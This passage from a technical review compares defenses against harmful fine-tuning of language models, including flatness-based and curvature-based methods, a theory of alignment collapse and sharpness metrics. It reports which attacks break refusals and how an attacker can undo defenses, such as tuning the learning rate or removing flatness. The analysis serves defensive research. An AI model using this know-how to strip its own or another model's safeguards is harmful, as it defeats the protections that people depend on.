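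Wu and colleagues fine-tuned three models on harmless Alpaca examples. The harmful score averaged 37.4% after ordinary fine-tuning and 23.1% with SAP, and the SAP models' answers matched the reference text at least as closely. The models had averaged 32.5% before fine-tuning, so SAP made them safer than they were at the start and must have taught them something from the safety pairs as well as preserving earlier training.

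SAP's protection carried over only weakly to later attacks on the weights. After 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning, a model trained with SAP had a harmful score about 5% lower than that of a model trained normally.

### Flatness, filtering and constraint

The table shows each method's results at a harmful share of 20%, or 25% for SAP. The tests used different models, tasks and judges, so each row is best read on its own. Task scores are percentages of correct answers, except SAP's, which measure similarity to reference answers.

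| Method and task | Harmful score, ordinary | Harmful score, defended | Task score, ordinary | Task score, defended | Extra cost per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibody, math | 23.9% | 1.2% | 10.9% | 15.1% | 1.8 times the training time |
| AsFT, news topics | 46.8% | 6.0% | 83.8% | 82.8% | Computing the penalty |
| SafeGrad, film reviews | 54.1% | 4.4% | 94.4% | 93.5% | 3.8 times the GPU memory-hours |
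| Panacea, math | 67.0% | 34.8% | 15.2% | 16.2% | Three gradients per step instead of one |
| SAP, instructions | 47.4% | 29.1% | 0.496 | 0.498 | About 2.5 times the time per step |

Lisa's measured effect depends heavily on the test. With 10% harmful data, it cut the harmful score from 15.6% to 3.8% in the Antibody paper and from 51.0% to 26.8% in the SafeGrad paper. In Li and colleagues' tests on five small models, the reduction was between 5.5 and 12.5 points.

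Antibody's alignment stage is the only part of these methods that seeks a flat loss. AsFT constrains the weights, SafeGrad combines a constraint with rehearsal of safe behavior, and Panacea benefits from steepness. Flatness still seems to make other defenses more effective. Nguyen and colleagues aligned Llama-2-7B with Booster and then used Lisa during the customer's training. Across three tasks with 20% harmful data, the harmful score averaged 1.8%, against 13.1% for Booster alone, 16.6% for Lisa alone, and 1.3% for Antibody. On Gemma-2-9B, Booster with Lisa did better than Antibody, scoring 2.7% against 4.7%. A provider may get most of the benefit by pairing a flat harmful loss with simple rehearsal.

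Fine-tuning on the customer's data with ASAM, a flatness-seeking optimizer, gave some protection when the data was harmless, but on poisoned data it would also flatten the loss around the harmful behavior the model was learning.

### More harmful data, or data that looks ordinary

Antibody's filter compares examples within a batch, and their influences always add up to one, so a batch containing only harmful examples still has full influence. This almost never happens with 25% harmful data and batches of 16. If a customer submitted only harmful data, however, every batch would be entirely harmful, and the flat harmful loss would be the main protection. An absolute threshold would avoid this problem but might reject legitimate examples.

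Panacea also weakens as the harmful share of the data grows. Its harmful score on GSM8K rose from 9.9% with 5% harmful data to 34.8% with 20%, although it still removed about half of the harmful answers at 20%. Defenses during fine-tuning can also help when all the data is harmful. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026) fine-tuned three open models on only harmful examples. With its defense, DR-SFT, it reported average attack success rates of 2.0% with HEx-PHI and 16.6% with BeaverTails.

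Ordinary-looking data is harder for a filter to catch. When Nguyen and colleagues mixed in 100 harmful examples from a different source, the scores still separated them from the customer's legitimate data, but those examples were openly harmful. In the "obedient agent" conversations described earlier, the model carries out innocent requests. It would be unlikely to refuse such requests, so Antibody would probably give these examples as much influence as any others.

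SafeGrad's correction may also miss some of this damage. Yi and colleagues found no conflict between harmless data and safety, but Wu and colleagues found that the gradient on harmless Alpaca data pointed partly toward harmful behavior, with a cosine similarity above 0.3 in many layers. Yi and colleagues compared the customer's gradient with one for preserving safe answers, while Wu and colleagues used a harmful direction that also includes learning to give harmful answers. Training on Alpaca teaches a model to follow instructions of every kind, which could make harmful answers more likely without directly opposing the training on refusals. A provider that checks only for conflict with refusals could miss that change.

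## How can fine-tuning break safety when its first steps look harmless?

A model's safety can be very sensitive to weight changes in a few directions and insensitive to changes in almost all others. Fine-tuning may begin by moving the weights only in harmless directions, then curve into a sensitive one as the model learns its new task. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, develop this idea into a theory in which the alignment loss grows with the fourth power of training time. Their experiments support the claim that a few directions matter most, but do not measure whether fine-tuning curves into them.

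### Why random updates should be safe

Suppose safety depends on d directions in a model with n weights. A random update puts about d/n of its squared length into those directions. With 100 sensitive directions and seven billion weights, that share is one part in 70 million, so training on an unrelated task should leave safety almost unchanged.

Fine-tuning often weakens safety even when the data looks especially safe. Guo and colleagues picked the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful training. After fine-tuning on them, Llama-3.1 still answered 52.7% of harmful prompts unsafely, compared with 76.2% after training on 100 random examples.

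Springer and colleagues say the argument from randomness fails because the task determines the updates, so they are not random, and because the updates change direction as the weights move.

### The instability condition

The theory assumes that the aligned model already gives each answer with exactly the probability its developer wants. The gradient of the alignment loss is then zero at the starting weights, and a small weight change Δ raises the loss by about ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F is the Fisher matrix for safe answers.

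Let g be the gradient of the customer's loss at the starting weights and G its Hessian. Let P be the operation that keeps only the part of a vector lying in the sensitive directions. The "alignment instability condition" has three parts:

1. Low-rank sensitivity: the alignment loss has a curvature of at least λ in each of d directions, and the curvatures in all other directions add up to no more than a small number ε.
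2. Initial orthogonality: the customer's gradient almost avoids those d directions, so ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
3. Curvature coupling: the curvature of the customer's loss turns the path toward them, so ‖F^½ P G g‖ ≥ γ for some positive γ.

The vector Gg describes how the gradient changes as the model starts to follow it. If t is the training time, meaning the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, the weights have moved by

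−t g + ½t² G g + smaller terms

The first term avoids the sensitive directions, but the second does not. It is negligible at first and grows faster.

### The fourth-power law in a toy model

A model with two weights, x and y, shows the effect. Let its alignment loss be ½λx², so that only x matters for safety, and let the customer's loss be

−y − cxy

Training starts at x = y = 0, where the downhill direction lies entirely along y. As y grows, the customer's loss develops a slope of −cy along x, so training starts to increase x as well. Early on, y is about t and x grows at a rate of about ct, which gives a drift of x = ½ct². The alignment loss is then

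½λ(½ct²)² = λc²t⁴/8

With λ = 100 and c = 0.02, the numbers are:

| Training time t | Movement along y | Drift along x | Alignment loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.16 | 1.28 |

Each doubling of the training time multiplies the alignment loss by 16, so safety can change little for a long time and then fail rapidly without any sudden change in the model.

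Flatness also delays failure less under this law than in the earlier one-weight example, where the model moved toward failure at a constant speed. If the safeguard fails at an alignment loss of 0.5, cutting the curvature λ from 100 to 1 delays the toy model's failure from about t = 3.2 to t = 10, so the attack takes roughly three times as long. In the one-weight example, the same cut made it take ten times as long.

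A check on the first update would find nothing wrong, because x does not move in that step. Springer and colleagues call the effect invisible to all existing defenses, but that is too strong. Once x is above zero, the alignment loss has a slope of λx that opposes the customer's gradient, so a method that recomputes the safety gradient at every step, as SafeGrad does, could detect the conflict. AsFT penalizes accumulated movement, so it does not depend on the first gradient either. Springer and colleagues acknowledge that projections might work if the defender kept updating them.

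### Gaps in the proof

The general theorem agrees with the toy model. If smaller terms are ignored, the drift, weighted by the square root of the curvature, is at least ½γt², so the alignment loss is at least γ²t⁴/8. In the toy model, γ = c√λ = 0.2, so γ²/8 = 0.005, which matches the table. The paper's main text gives the growth as λγ²t⁴, which counts λ twice because γ already includes the curvature. The proof in the appendix gives γ²t⁴.

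A more serious problem is that the formula ½ΔᵀFΔ omits terms that can be as large as a constant times t³. The theorem covers only small t, where t³ is larger than t⁴ (ten times larger at t = 0.1), so subtracting the omitted terms can make the proof's lower bound negative. The toy model doesn't have this problem because its alignment loss is exactly quadratic.

Part of the law still holds if the safety curvature along the customer's gradient is exactly zero. The t³ term must then vanish, because otherwise the alignment loss would drop below its minimum on one side of the starting point. Other t⁴ terms would remain, however, and could make the total larger or smaller than γ²t⁴/8.

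Several other assumptions limit where the law applies:

- It describes plain gradient descent with very small steps, not AdamW with random batches.
- The second condition permits a slight initial overlap, which causes drift from the start. In the toy model, an overlap of 0.001 would contribute more drift than the curving until t = 0.1, and the alignment loss would at first grow with t².
- The main theorem treats the sensitive directions as fixed. An extension lets them rotate during training, but only if the coupling is strong enough to outweigh the rotation.

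The paper calls the loss of safety "structurally inevitable", but the theorem applies only to models and tasks that meet all three parts of the condition.

### What the experiments confirm

To test the first part, Springer and colleagues estimated the Fisher matrix for each module of two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, from 100 safe answers. A few directions dominated in every module. Some of this pattern is guaranteed, because a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 directions with nonzero curvature. The steep decline in curvature within those 100 directions is more informative. Guo and colleagues also found safety curvature concentrated in a few directions.

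The researchers then fine-tuned both models on seven datasets and computed an overlap score, ΔᵀFΔ, from each model's weight change. They compared it with how harmful Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the model's answers to 520 harmful requests, on a scale from 1 to 5. The harmfulness scores for Llama-3.2-3B were:

| Fine-tuning data | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 1.77 | 1.10 |
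| 100 random Alpaca examples | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| 100 math problems | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 Alpaca examples chosen to damage safety | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful examples | 4.51 | 4.89 |

With full fine-tuning, the overlap score was higher for the bad-advice and openly harmful datasets than for the ordinary ones, but it did not distinguish the specially chosen Alpaca examples. With LoRA, the score had no clear relationship to harmfulness. The paper states that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful, but LoRA training on summaries or math left Llama's harmfulness score essentially unchanged.

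The overlap score measures how far a model has moved in sensitive directions, regardless of how it got there, so it would also be high if the gradient had pointed in those directions from the first step. Springer and colleagues did not measure γ, which they consider too computationally demanding, or track whether the alignment loss grew with t⁴. The score also requires the fine-tuned weights, so a provider could use it to screen a finished model but not to predict a dataset's effect before training.

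### Flattening only the safety-critical weights

If a few directions carry most of the risk, a developer could try to flatten the loss only there. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, do this with a method named ShaPO (sharpness-aware preference optimization). It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers so that the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the other. ShaPO works as follows:

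1. It trains a linear probe to distinguish safe answers from unsafe ones using the hidden states of the final layer. The probe's weights define a direction p.
2. It scores each neuron by |vᵀp|, where v is the vector that the neuron adds to the hidden states, and selects the top 1%.
3. At every fifth training step, it applies SAM but disturbs only the selected weights, while still updating the whole model.

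Yang and colleagues tested whether these neurons matter by perturbing weights to raise the alignment loss as much as possible. Fewer than 0.5% of neurons accounted for over 80% of the worst-case increase, and the top 1% accounted for over 90%. Randomly chosen groups of the same size contributed far less.

The headline results look dramatic. On four safety benchmarks that differed from the training data, Llama-3-8B had an average ASR of 22.9% after DPO and 1.4% after ShaPO. A second version of ShaPO, which takes its preferences from a separate reward model, reached 0.7%. But Dr.DPO, a variant of DPO designed for unreliable labels, had already reached 2.1% without any flattening, and the ShaPO runs appear to build on it. An experiment with plain DPO isolates the effect of flattening. The table gives the ASR according to two automated judges:

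| Weights flattened | Familiar prompts, MD-Judge | Familiar prompts, NVIDIA judge | New benchmarks, MD-Judge | New benchmarks, NVIDIA judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 14.4% | 28.8% | 16.9% |
| Random selection | 26.9% | 14.3% | 28.6% | 16.9% |
| All | 25.6% | 13.0% | 26.8% | 15.1% |
| Safety-critical only | 27.3% | 13.9% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Flattening only the safety-critical weights lowered the attack success rate on new benchmarks by less than three points. On those benchmarks, it beat flattening all the weights by at most one point, and it did slightly worse on familiar prompts. Training Llama-3-8B took 89 minutes with ShaPO and 46 with DPO.

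ShaPO also still performed well when the researchers reversed up to 40% of the preference labels. The version with a reward model did best, but that model was trained on uncorrupted labels, so this version had information that the competing methods lacked.

These experiments tested noisy preferences and unfamiliar prompts, not harmful fine-tuning. New prompts don't change the weights, so good results on them don't show that safety survives a weight change. The measured curvature suggests a modest benefit at best. ShaPO's largest Hessian eigenvalue was 6.2, compared with 9.5 for Dr.DPO. All else equal, that would let the weights move about 23% further before safety fails, and under the fourth-power law, fine-tuning would take about 11% longer to reach that point.

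### Evidence that the landscape survives

Results in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* seem to contradict the picture of collapse. Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) measured the loss on individual examples before and after fine-tuning six models. The correlation between the losses before and after was 0.77 to 0.995 on HEx-PHI's harmful requests, compared with −0.06 to 0.55 on ordinary instructions from Dolly and Alpaca.

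They also mapped the loss of Llama-3-8B along two directions in weight space. Fine-tuning changed the pattern of curvature by 1.5% for harmful content and 20.4% for general content. With LoRA, the changes were 12.8% and 72.0%, respectively. They infer that fine-tuning leaves the structure behind safe behavior largely intact.

Those numbers make the evidence look stronger than it is. A correlation doesn't change when every example shifts by the same amount. If three harmful texts had losses of 7, 8 and 9 before fine-tuning and 4, 5 and 6 afterwards, the correlation would be 1, even though the model had become much more likely to produce all three. HEx-PHI also contains requests without answers, and the paper defines its loss over the input text, so the loss may largely reflect how predictable a request's wording is, which has little to do with whether the model refuses it. And if safety depends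 on a small number of special directions, testing only two directions could easily miss them.

The repair method that Bach and colleagues built on this idea is better evidence. They look for a weight change that makes harmful text less likely while barely affecting the customer's task:

Δ = H⁻¹f

Here f is the gradient of the loss on harmful text, and H is the Hessian of the loss on the customer's data. Multiplying by H⁻¹ shrinks the update in directions where the customer's loss is steeply curved. If f = (1, 1) and the customer's loss has curvatures of 100 and 1 in those two directions, the update is (0.01, 1). The method approximates H⁻¹, changes only the LoRA weights, and runs three rounds of about seven minutes each.

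| Model | Harmful answers before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After repair | Math accuracy after fine-tuning | Math accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% | 25.5% | 3.0% | 72.4% | 76.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0% | 24.7% | 1.5% | 60.2% | 75.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0% | 21.4% | 0.0% | 19.6% | 22.1% |

The repair slightly hurt performance on the customer's task, raising Llama-3.1's loss on Dolly from 1.2 to 1.3. It was also fairly shallow. When an attacker supplied the first four tokens of a compliant answer, the repaired Llama-3.1 complied 63.0% of the time, compared with 78.4% without the repair and 47.4% for the original model. The repaired Qwen model tolerated random weight changes better than the other fine-tuned versions, but random changes seldom point in the sensitive directions. The researchers did not test whether the repair would survive more fine-tuning.

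### Can both accounts hold?

In the toy model, the alignment loss landscape keeps the same shape, ½λx², throughout training, and safety fails because x changes. At t = 4, the model has moved about 4 along y and only 0.16 along x. Resetting x to zero removes the entire alignment loss of 1.28 and raises the customer's loss only from about −4.01 to −4.00. This matches Bach and colleagues' finding that a targeted repair can restore most refusals with little harm to task performance. It would also help explain why ten safety examples were enough to restore refusals in Guo and colleagues' models.

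The two papers disagree about what fine-tuning disturbs. Bach and colleagues describe safety as occupying a distinct region that training on a task largely leaves alone, whereas the instability condition requires training to push the model into the sensitive directions. Harmful answers from Llama-3.1 rose from 1.4% to 25.5%, which shows that fine-tuning changed something that matters for safety.

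Safety may not have directions of its own. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, took the main directions of the weight change between base and aligned versions of five models. Keeping only the part of a later update that lay in those directions preserved more of its effect than keeping an equally large part in random directions. This held for updates that taught math and for updates that taught harmful behavior. Removing those directions from an update trained on a mixture of math and harmful data lowered math accuracy and harmfulness together.

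Directions with large weight changes need not have high curvature, so this does not refute Springer and colleagues. But if useful tasks rely on the same sensitive directions as safety, a customer's gradient may overlap with those directions from the first step. The second part of the instability condition would then fail, and the alignment loss would grow with the square of training time even if the path did not curve.

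## Does measured sharpness predict resistance to harmful fine-tuning?

So far, nobody has shown that measured sharpness predicts resistance to harmful fine-tuning. Several kinds of sharpness-aware training make safety last longer, but that doesn't mean sharpness measured before an attack predicts which models will resist it. The published tests of this compare only two or three models each. In the most detailed curvature measurements, extra safety training made a model's safety loss about a hundred times flatter, but fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples still broke its refusals.

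ASAM lowered attack success rates after harmless fine-tuning, but that doesn't show that measured sharpness predicts resistance. ASAM also changes the course of training in other ways, so its benefit may not come from measured flatness. Sharpness could also predict resistance without affecting it, if extra safety examples both flatten the alignment loss and separately protect refusals.

### What researchers measure

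The simplest measure moves the weights in random directions and averages the rise in loss. A worst-case measure, like the one in SAM, looks for the most damaging move within a radius. At a minimum of the loss, and for a small radius R, the two are approximately

average rise = ½R² × (sum of all curvatures) / n

worst rise = ½R² × (largest curvature)

where n is the number of weights. Suppose that a model has a million weights, a curvature of 100 in one direction and no curvature in any other. A random move of length 1 raises the loss by 0.00005 on average, while the worst move raises it by 50. If safety depends on a few directions, random tests will nearly always miss them. The tests by Yang and colleagues showed this kind of unevenness, with models tolerating much larger moves along the alignment direction than along a harmful one.

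Worst-case measures are also imperfect, because gradient ascent finds only an approximate maximum and the direction that raises the alignment loss fastest may not be the one an attacker's training follows. A measurement at the starting weights can also miss a sensitive direction that the training path curves into later. This curving gives rise to the fourth-power law of Springer and colleagues.

Other researchers compute the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. Some use the Fisher matrix instead, because it needs only first derivatives. Both describe the loss only very close to the current weights, and fine-tuning may move the weights out of that region within a few steps.

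Two-dimensional plots are easier to read but hard to compare. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021) studied image classifiers trained to withstand small malicious changes to their inputs. Training with the Adam optimizer or with small batches made the classifiers more robust, but their plots did not look flatter. A classifier trained with another method, designed to find flat minima, looked flat along random directions but very sharp along adversarial ones.

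Stutz and colleagues then compared numerical measures of flatness across many classifiers, using the loss on maliciously altered images. Flatter models tended to be more robust to such images, and the relationship was stronger for the average-case measure than for the worst-case one. The researchers warn that flatness of the ordinary loss cannot be expected to track this robustness. Predicting resistance to harmful fine-tuning also requires choosing which loss to measure, because the alignment loss can be flat where the harmful loss is steep.

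### Why eigenvalues depend on scale

Rescaling a network's weights can change its eigenvalues without changing its behavior. In some networks, multiplying the weights by a constant c leaves every output the same, because later layers normalize the result. The loss at cw then equals the loss at w, and differentiating twice gives

H(cw) = H(w) / c²

Doubling the weights should therefore divide every curvature by four, and halving them should multiply it by four. One classifier that Stutz and colleagues tested had a largest eigenvalue of 1990. This eigenvalue fell to 505 when they doubled the weights and rose to 7936 when they halved them, close to the predicted 498 and 7960, but the model's robustness did not change. Across their models, the largest eigenvalue did not correlate with robustness.

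Scale does affect an attacker who cannot change the learning rate. Doubling the weights halves the gradient and doubles the distance the model has to move, so plain gradient descent needs four times as many steps. But an attacker who can quadruple the learning rate recovers the original training path exactly. A raw eigenvalue may therefore help predict resistance to one fixed attack, but not to an attacker who tunes the learning rate.

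The usual correction resembles ASAM's, with the radius set layer by layer in proportion to the size of the weights:

‖δ_l‖ ≤ ξ‖w_l‖ for every layer l

With ξ = 0.01, for example, each layer's weights can move by at most 1% of their length. A sharpness measure that uses this relative limit has the same value for the original and rescaled networks.

### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, proposed a score meant to measure a model's risk before fine-tuning. They moved the weights of four open chat models along random directions, scaled to the size of each layer, and tested each altered model on 80 harmful requests. The attack success rate stayed low near the original weights and then jumped, almost like a step function. They call the region where it stayed low a "safety basin". General abilities instead peaked at the original weights and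 declined gradually.

Their score, VISAGE, is the average safety margin over moves of up to half the size of each layer's weights:

VISAGE = average of (100 − ASR)

VISAGE is an average over three random directions. A model that refuses every request across four fifths of the range and answers 90% of them in the remaining fifth would score 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 10 = 82. The score therefore depends on both how wide the basin is and how safe the model is inside it. The published formula appears to leave out any point where the ASR reaches 100%. Taken literally, it would give a perfect score to a model with a very narrow basin if the model's safety failed completely outside that basin.

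To test the score, Peng and colleagues fine-tuned two of the models on harmful examples and gave each 520 harmful requests.

| Model | VISAGE | ASR before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 85.3 | 0.2% | 85.2% | 90.2% | 95.4% |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 73.3 | 2.5% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 96.7% |

The model with the higher score was slightly safer after every attack, but a score with no predictive value would rank two models correctly half the time. After ten examples, both models were already very unsafe, and the four-point gap between them was less than two standard errors, counting only the uncertainty from the choice of requests. Vicuna also had the higher ASR before the attack, so an ordinary safety test would have given the same ranking.

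Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-instruct would have been a better test, but Peng and colleagues did not report doing so. It had a higher VISAGE than Llama-2 but answered slightly more harmful requests (0.38% compared with 0.19%), so the two measures give opposite safety rankings.

VISAGE also depends on the system prompt. With the same weights, removing the default prompt from one version of Mistral-7B lowered its score from 74.1 to 20.8, and using Llama-2's prompt raised it to 85.7. The score therefore describes a model together with its prompt, and anyone who has the weights can change the prompt.

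Peng and colleagues say that safety is lost when fine-tuning moves the model out of its basin. Their plots of training on 100 harmful examples show the weights moving from a region of low ASR to one of high ASR. But they define the basin by its low ASR, so any model that becomes unsafe has left it by definition, and the explanation adds little.

### Moving away from the edge

Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, also use a plot to explain why a defense works. Their method starts from the weight change that safety alignment produced in each matrix, ΔW = W_aligned − W_base. A singular value decomposition splits ΔW into rank-one pieces ordered by size. LoX adds an extra copy of the largest pieces:

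W_LoX = W_aligned + α × (the k largest pieces of ΔW)

k is the smallest number of pieces that recovers nearly all of the aligned model's safety. For the main model, k was six and α was 1.25, which makes those pieces 2.25 times their original size. The method requires no training, but it requires the weights from before and after alignment.

The researchers aligned Llama-2-7B on either 65,600 or 22,500 preference examples, then fine-tuned it with and without LoX. Every model had an attack success rate of 0% before fine-tuning.

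| Fine-tuning data | 65,600 examples, no LoX | 65,600 examples, LoX | 22,500 examples, no LoX | 22,500 examples, LoX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math problems (GSM8K) | 11% | 0% | 47% | 13% |
| Dolly | 52% | 7% | not tested | not tested |
| Alpaca | 32% | 9% | 69% | 56% |
| "Obedient agent" examples | 84.3% | 42.3% | 69.3% | 81.3% |
| Openly harmful examples | 63% | 9% | not tested | not tested |

LoX helped in seven of these eight comparisons, and math accuracy fell by one point or less. It was less reliable with the more weakly aligned model, and it made that model worse in the "obedient agent" attack. The benefit also disappeared when Perin and colleagues trained on math problems at a high learning rate of 0.0001. The model with LoX was then no safer than the baseline after one or six passes through the data, and less safe after two.

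The LoX paper attributes the method's gains to flatness. It plots the attack success rate over a plane defined by the direction in which LoX moves the model and the average direction in which fine-tuning moves it. The aligned model sits in a narrow valley close to an unsafe region, and LoX moves it to a wider safe area. The plot is more informative than one based on random directions because one axis follows actual fine-tuning. But it covers only one model and two harmless datasets, and the paper gives no numerical measure of flatness.

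Distance could explain the plot just as well. Suppose a model is safe whenever a single weight x is above 1, and alignment has set x to 2. Fine-tuning lowers x by 1.5 to 0.5, which makes the model unsafe. If an extrapolation like LoX first raises x to 4.5, the same fine-tuning leaves it at 3, so the model stays safe. The ASR is zero and flat around both x = 2 and x = 4.5, so a local sharpness measure would not distinguish these starting points. A measure with a large radius, such as VISAGE, could detect the difference.

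### Curvature along the path of fine-tuning

The more direct evidence that curvature predicts forgetting comes from tests of general abilities. Watts and colleagues fine-tuned models with 60 million weights to write code and measured forgetting as the rise in pretraining loss. They compared this rise with the prediction ½ΔᵀHΔ, where Δ is the weight change from fine-tuning and H is the Hessian of the pretraining loss.

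The formula's estimates were usually too high, so it works as a rough upper bound. They were close when the fine-tuning learning rate was small or pretraining had been short, and they were more accurate for models pretrained with SAM than with AdamW. The SAM models also had lower curvature along Δ at every length of pretraining. Watts and colleagues conclude that the SAM models forget less because the loss is flatter in the direction of fine-tuning, not because fine-tuning moves them less.

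This supports flatness as an explanation, but a developer cannot use it to make a forecast, because Δ is known only after fine-tuning and depends on the starting model as well as the data. The same paper also reports a measurement that needs no fine-tuning, the rise in loss after adding random noise to the weights. This noise sensitivity tracked forgetting across several training recipes. Pretraining with SAM, higher peak learning rates or shorter annealing reduced both, and SAM's advantage in both tests was largest after the longest pretraining.

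A smaller comparison gave a less orderly result. In *No Free Efficiency*, Liu, Sakuma and colleagues (2026) measured sharpness, the worst-case rise in loss, for three seven-billion-weight math models, then fine-tuned each on film reviews with LoRA. The table gives sharpness on GSM8K and the average score on seven math benchmarks.

| Model | Sharpness | Math score before | Math score after | Points lost |
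|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 0.06 | 56.1% | 55.2% | 0.9 |
| Eurus-2-7B-PRIME | 0.56 | 53.7% | 20.8% | 32.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo | 0.91 | 53.9% | 47.5% | 6.3 |

The flattest model forgot least, but the sharpest one forgot far less than the model of intermediate sharpness. These models went through different training pipelines, so sharpness is only one of several differences that could explain the result. Neither experiment tested refusals, which may depend on fewer directions than math or programming ability does.

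Rosati and colleagues report that models protected by earlier defenses against tampering often have a locally flat loss and lose their resistance when an attacker removes that flatness. This suggests that flatness contributes to those models' resistance, but it doesn't show that flatter models stay resistant longer.

### Flatter after alignment, but still fragile

The strongest evidence that sharpness does not predict resistance to harmful fine-tuning comes from Guo and colleagues, who measured curvature and safety in the same model. They estimated a Fisher matrix for each module from 100 harmful prompts paired with refusals. They then compared each matrix's top eigenvalue, their measure of sharpness, before extra safety training, after that training, and after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples.

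Extra safety training on about 10,000 examples lowered the top eigenvalues roughly a hundredfold in most layers. If resistance followed the formula for curvature, the weights should then have been able to move about ten times as far for the same rise in alignment loss. Yet fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples still raised the model's ASR to 59.6%. With 100 Dolly examples, the ASR reached 64.5%, only slightly below the 66.9% of the version without the extra safety training.

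Fine-tuning then changed the curvature unevenly. The middle layers became even flatter, but the top eigenvalue in one module of the last layer rose by a factor of 11.2. In a model trained to answer science questions, measured for comparison, the same eigenvalue rose by a factor of only 1.2. The science model's accuracy fell from 90.9% to 77.4%, a much smaller change than the loss of refusals. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model still recognizes harmful requests, but that fine-tuning disrupts the late computation that turns this recognition into a refusal.

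The hundredfold drop may partly reflect how they measured curvature. Their Fisher matrix averages the squared gradients of the log-probability of a refusal, and those gradients shrink as the model becomes more confident. In the earlier example with only two possible answers, the gradient of ln p along the log-odds z is 1 − p, where p is the probability of refusing. The measured value is its square:

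(1 − p)²

Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers this value a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 0.0001, even if z stays equally sensitive to the weights. The true curvature along z, p(1 − p), falls only about ninefold. The prompts also came from the safety training set, where the model should be especially confident. The measured flatness could therefore mostly reflect how well the model had learned its refusals.

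In the two-answer example, a change in confidence would scale the gradients in every layer by the same factor, so confidence alone does not explain why the last layer became sharper while the middle layers became flatter. This difference between layers suggests a real change in how refusals depend on the weights. But Guo and colleagues observed this change only after safety had collapsed, so it could be a result of the collapse and cannot serve as an early warning.

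They also tried to test whether the last layer causes the failure. At the point where the model chooses the first word of its answer, they replaced the fine-tuned model's final hidden state with the safe model's, which restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. This result was nearly guaranteed because the model computes its next word directly from that state, so replacing it would repair nearly all the damage whichever layer caused it.

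### A study that could settle the question

A decisive study would need many models, because a measure unrelated to resistance would still rank three models correctly one time in six. With about 30 models, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5. The models should come from several families and include both defended and undefended versions. Peng and colleagues found that larger models have wider safety basins, so the study would also have to separate the effect of sharpness from that of size.

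Researchers would measure sharpness and record their predictions before any attack. They would need average and worst-case measures, corrected for scale, on both the alignment loss and the harmful loss. They would then fine-tune every model on harmless, mixed and purely harmful data, using LoRA and full-parameter training at several learning rates, and count the steps until the attack success rate passed a set threshold. Counting steps would reveal differences that the two-model test could not, because both models in that test had nearly failed by the first measurement.

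Each attack would need repeated runs, because small changes in the setup can alter the outcome. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* reports surprising variation in safety results after seemingly trivial changes to fine-tuning. In one of Rosati and colleagues' relearning attacks, a defended model took an average of 223 steps to fail, with a standard deviation of 248. Perin and colleagues report an attack success rate of 33% in one place and 47% in another for what appears to be the same model and attack.

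Finally, sharpness would have to predict resistance better than simpler information, such as the ASR before the attack or the amount of safety training. Rescaled copies of some models would also help test a sharpness measure. If the measure predicts different resistance for two copies that behave identically, it should lose its apparent predictive value once the attacker tunes the learning rate for each copy.

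No published study appears to do all this. Rosati and colleagues have much of the attack data, including the number of fine-tuning steps before failure for about ten earlier defenses at up to five learning rates, but they did not measure sharpness before the attacks and compare it with the results. Adding a basic worst-case sharpness estimate would take only a few gradient computations per model. But nearly all the defended models started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so any correlation among them might not hold for other model families.

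## Does steep curvature slow an attacker better than flatness?

Some researchers protect models by making the harmful loss steeply curved in some directions instead of flat. Steep curvature forces an attacker to use a small learning rate, and if it is extreme enough, ordinary fine-tuning ruins the model before it learns anything. This extreme version also blocks harmless fine-tuning, and an attacker who understands it can undo it. A milder method, BECON, combines uneven curvature with a flat harmful loss. It usually protects better than flatness alone when the provider runs the fine-tuning, but a long attack on released weights defeats it about as thoroughly as it defeats older defenses.

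### Why steep curvature limits the learning rate

Suppose that an attacker's loss depends on two weights, x and y:

L = ½(κx² + y²)

The curvature is κ along x and 1 along y, so the condition number is κ. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηκ and y by 1 − η. If η is above 2/κ, |x| grows at every step and training diverges. The steep direction therefore limits the learning rate even if the attacker only needs to change y.

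At a learning rate of 1/κ, x reaches zero in one step, but y is only multiplied by 1 − 1/κ at each step. The best constant rate, 2/(κ + 1), roughly halves the number of steps. The table shows how many steps it takes to reduce both weights to within 1% of their starting distance from the minimum.

| Condition number | Learning rate at which training stops converging | Steps at a rate of 1/κ | Steps at the best constant rate |
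|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 44 | 23 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 4,603 | 2,303 |

Only the ratio of the curvatures matters here. If a defender makes the whole loss 100 times flatter, the attacker can multiply the learning rate by 100 and follow the same path.

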